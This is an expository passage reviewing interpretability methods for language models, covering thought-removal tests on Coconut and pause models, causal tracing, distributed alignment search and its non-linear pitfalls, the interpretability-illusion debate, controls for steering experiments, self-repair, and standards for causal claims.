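The most direct test of whether a model needs its thoughts is to remove them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with thoughts to the left of each arrow and without them to the right:

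| Model | Graph task, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Explicit | 79.0 | 41.9 | 53.3 |
| Pause | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |

Coconut doesn't need its thoughts on the graph task, where the search pattern appeared, but on arithmetic it loses 28 points without them with GPT-2 and 21 with Llama. The pause model, in which no thought feeds into the next, loses 5 points with GPT-2 and 23 with Llama when its pause tokens are removed. Most of Coconut's loss with GPT-2 therefore probably comes from the feedback. The loss with Llama is weaker evidence that Coconut reasons in its thoughts, because the pause model's loss shows that a model can depend on having extra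 positions to compute in, or simply on the format it trained with.

The perturbed Coconut improved on arithmetic when its thoughts were removed. Its training included stages with fewer thoughts and more written steps, so it may have reverted to writing out the steps. Its accuracy without thoughts was 39.1%, close to the explicit model's 41.9%.

### Use as a matter of degree

A model that manages without its thoughts may still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a model on one problem (the clean run), on another problem with a different answer (the corrupted run), and on the second problem again with some activations copied from the first (the patched run). They scored the copied activations by

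$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a run's output probabilities are from those of the clean run. If copying lowers the divergence from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that copying fully restored the clean output, and a negative score means that it made matters worse.

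On the graph task, copying activations at the prompt's tokens restored much of the output, but copying the thoughts restored none of it. On arithmetic with GPT-2, copying a single thought had little effect, but copying all of Coconut's thoughts together restored the output better than copying anything else. With Llama, copying all of Coconut's thoughts had almost no effect, although removing them had lowered the score by 21 points. Removal and copying therefore measure different things, since a thought may be necessary for the answer without being enough to determine it.

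A further test changed only part of each thought. For each position, they found the few directions $B$ to which the model's loss was most sensitive and rescaled the thought along them:

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes the part of the thought along the sensitive directions, and a value above 1 amplifies it. As a control, Aswal and colleagues did the same with an equal number of random directions. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while deleting random ones had no effect. On the graph task, deletion did no harm, but strongly amplifying the sensitive directions changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random ones. They conclude that models can use their thoughts to varying degrees, and that the thoughts on the graph task have a weak influence rather than none.

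The arithmetic result is convincing, but the conclusion about the graph task is weaker. The researchers amplified the directions by up to 100 times, and a response at that strength shows only that the network can react to them. The control also matches the number of directions but not the size of the push, which has length $(\alpha-1)\lVert B^\top h\rVert$ and so depends on how much of the thought lies along the chosen directions. Five random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would typically contain about 8% of a thought's length, and the sensitive ones might contain far more. Tracing the outputs of the attention modules separately gives better evidence, and it showed that thoughts had small effects on the graph task at normal strength.

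In GPT-2, thoughts that had little influence also hardly changed from one step to the next, which suggested that change between steps might indicate that the model was using the thoughts. This did not hold for Llama, where Coconut's thoughts on arithmetic were nearly static even though removing them greatly lowered accuracy. All these models are small and use at most six thoughts.

Studies of persistent states in reasoning models could use a matched model too. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another on the same solutions with the sentences shuffled, then feed both copies the same texts. If the states lasted equally long in both, learning to reason in order could not explain their persistence.

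### Interchange accuracy

An intervention can also test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, stores the result as a variable, and then compares it with the result for the second pair. To look for this variable, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the part of the activation thought to hold the variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. If the first pair matches in the base but not in the source, the network should now behave as though the base's first pair did not match. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does when its variable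 is swapped in the same way.

The variable needn't correspond to particular units, so the researcher first applies an invertible map $\phi$, the alignment map, to the activations. With $z = \phi(h)$ split into the variable's coordinates $z_V$ and the rest $z_R$, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = \phi^{-1}\big(z_V^{\text{source}},\; z_R^{\text{base}}\big)$$

In distributed alignment search, the most common version of this method, $\phi$ is a rotation that the researcher trains to make interchange accuracy as high as possible. Nothing in the definition requires a rotation, though. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

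- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This is because each activation identifies the input it came from. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer itself from the mixed coordinates, and select an activation that the network turns into that answer. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can find one. With the most flexible map, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% in small networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

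They found the same in language models on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" and has to continue with "Anna". Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, so the map had learned something about particular names.

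A linear map leaves much less room for this, because it can rotate and recombine the coordinates but can't look up a separate answer for each input. On Pythia-410M, the interchange accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But using a linear map assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear form. In the comparison task, the variable seemed to fade by the third layer with linear maps, while nonlinear maps found it equally well in every layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these two answers. Choosing a probe raises the same problem. Linear maps are not entirely reliable either, because their interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task.

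### Three checks on distributed alignment search

A post by Shengwei Ming, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, tests the linear method on one of its best-known results, which concerns a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm has one variable for negation and one for the relation between two key words. Ming searched 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9. Interchange accuracy ranged from 0.872 to 0.952 across three runs.

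In the first check, Ming replaced all the weights with random numbers, and accuracy fell to between 0.36 and 0.39. In the second, Ming randomised the network from the top down. Accuracy was still 0.947 with only the classifier that reads out the answer randomised, but fell to 0.551 once the randomisation reached layer 9. In the third, Ming kept the trained network and replaced the algorithm with a false one. Accuracy was 0.507 with shuffled answers and 0.503 with random variables. Ming concludes that the method passed all three checks.

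This is reassuring about the rotation, but two of the checks are easier to pass than they seem. The random networks scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing, and their score on the task was 0.333. If that score is an average over two equally common classes, it is what a network gets by always giving the same answer. A network that hardly responds to its input is also hard to steer, so even a flexible method has little to exploit. Neither false algorithm had a rule that could carry over from training to test examples, so any method would score at chance. Ming acknowledges that a plausible but wrong algorithm would be a stronger test.

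In the second check, when the classifier and the top layer were random, the network's answers were as poor as those of the fully random network, but interchange accuracy was 0.682. Alignment search can therefore find partial agreement with an algorithm in a network that no longer carries it out, perhaps because the lower layers still contain the algorithm's variables.

### A direction that works only when patched

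Linear interventions can also mislead in a way that random networks would not reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. A patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ leaves the third unit unchanged. The two activations differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the component of this difference along $v$ is $(2,2,0)$. The patched activation is therefore $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes exactly as it would if $v$ carried the input, but the patch has this effect by using variation in the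 first unit to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They searched for a direction encoding which name came first, once in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

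| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that later computation ignores. An MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on what it adds to the running sum. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the effect of the direction in the running sum. The top row is even simpler evidence that the MLP does not normally carry the signal. If it did, copying its whole activation should have carried the signal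 too.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the check rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the good direction is $(0,0,1)$, and removing its disconnected part leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

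That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 under this procedure, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction in its hidden layer. The example is therefore too small for the check to distinguish good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

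The criticisms of the larger experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that a 46.7% reduction in preference flipped only 4.2% of the answers. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference falls by half but the answer stays the same. In another experiment, on factual recall, each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and evaluated on the same pair, so it may do no more than produce that one answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, interchange accuracy was 70% in the running sum and 4% in the MLP. Both groups find that this MLP carries almost none of the signal, and they differ mainly over what to call a direction in it that still affects the output.

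### What an intervention should beat

An intervention that changes the output may have done so for several uninteresting reasons. Each needs its own comparison:

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A rerun without the intervention | Luck, and the selection of inputs that happened to fail before |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of that size would do |
| Random subspaces of equal dimension | Changing that many dimensions would do |
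| A direction computed from shuffled labels | The procedure for finding directions would do without the concept |
| A direction with equal side effects | General disruption would do |

The transplant of regimes into base models lacked the top two comparisons.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied three of these controls to steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For each of seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests, the direction is the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. In four models, these directions changed behaviour much more than random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, or directions that disturbed unrelated outputs equally. Steering with them could still harm the models' performance. Raj chose steering strengths that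 seemed to lower scores on three benchmarks by at most one percentage point, then tested these settings on new questions. Only 37.5% of these settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

Steering a model along a random direction can change its outputs, so a random-direction baseline can give different results from a baseline with no steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured share of a category labelled "social" in a model's outputs by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, steering along the tested direction raised the share by 23.70 points one way and lowered it by 17.78 the other, relative to the random direction. Relative to no steering, the effects were about +17 and −24 points. The increase is larger against the first baseline and the decrease is larger against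 the second, so reporting only one would give the wrong impression of which way the model is easier to push. The paper used only one random direction.

A steering direction can have a larger effect than random directions without controlling the behaviour it is named after. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the effect of five random vectors of equal length from the effect of steering. The remaining standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. The directions probably encoded something about the labels as well as the behaviour, so reversing the labels made their effects oppose each other. A comparison with random vectors can't detect this because those vectors encode neither.

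### Used structure that looks unused

A negative result can also mislead. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a second head adds 1. If the first head is deleted and the second then adds 3 instead of 1, the score falls by only 1 point. A researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the first head's normal contribution by two thirds.

Language models can partly compensate for disabled components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer while a model recalls facts, another layer increases its effect to compensate. The paper calls this surprising, since no layer goes missing in normal use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for single attention heads in several models and on ordinary text. It was noisy and incomplete, so deletion usually still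 has some effect.

Part of the compensation may come from weaker opposition to the model's answer rather than from backup components. In the task with two names, certain heads copy the right name to the output and others suppress it. When researchers delete the copying heads, the suppressing heads weaken too, so the drop in performance is smaller than the copying heads' contribution.

Researchers often delete an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats either choice as a push whose size varies from one input to another. A small effect may therefore mean that the push was small.

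Researchers can look for backups by deleting the main components and measuring how much more the others then affect the answer. They can also compare deletion with restoration. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, deleting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If both are needed, deleting one is enough to lose the answer, and both must be restored to recover it. For example, a second copy of the information could explain why deleting the subspace that predicts correctness changed few of a model's answers.

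### How much a causal claim requires

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference, which distinguishes three kinds of question:

- Association: do these activations go together with refusals?
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: would this particular prompt have led to a refusal if the activations had been different?

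Evidence that answers one kind of question doesn't by itself answer another. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They do not conclude that the findings were wrong. They judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the study is better evidence about wording than about errors.

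Their rule for steering is that a researcher who claims the model itself represents a concept along a steering direction should show more than a change in behaviour. The direction should also work on other kinds of input, leave other concepts unchanged and combine sensibly with the rest of the computation.

Some researchers think this asks too much. They take the pragmatic view that a method is good if it succeeds at useful test tasks, whatever it reveals about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task carries over to the real task only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test but fail on the real task. This is a good reply where safety depends on behaviour in new situations, but it matters less where a tool will only face inputs like those in the test. Joshi and colleagues also admit that counterfactual evidence is exceptionally hard to get. Even when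 every intervention has the predicted effect, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that this proves little if the alignment map could take any form.

Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply to Makelov and colleagues, objects to talk of a crisis in interpretability. He thinks that interpretability researchers agonise over their methods more than anyone else in AI, and he doesn't accept that their field is in worse shape than others. Post-training researchers also faced reports that apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data, and they carried on and made progress. Potts also thinks a few years is far too short a time to judge an aim as ambitious as fully reverse-engineering a large model.

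The comparison with other fields is fair, but it doesn't make any particular finding more reliable. Potts regards structure found in random networks as perhaps the greatest risk for learned interventions. To address this, Potts prefers testing an alignment on cases unlike those used to find it, since alignments with random networks have not carried over to those cases in any meaningful way. The choice of cases matters, because a test with familiar names would not have exposed the flexible maps.
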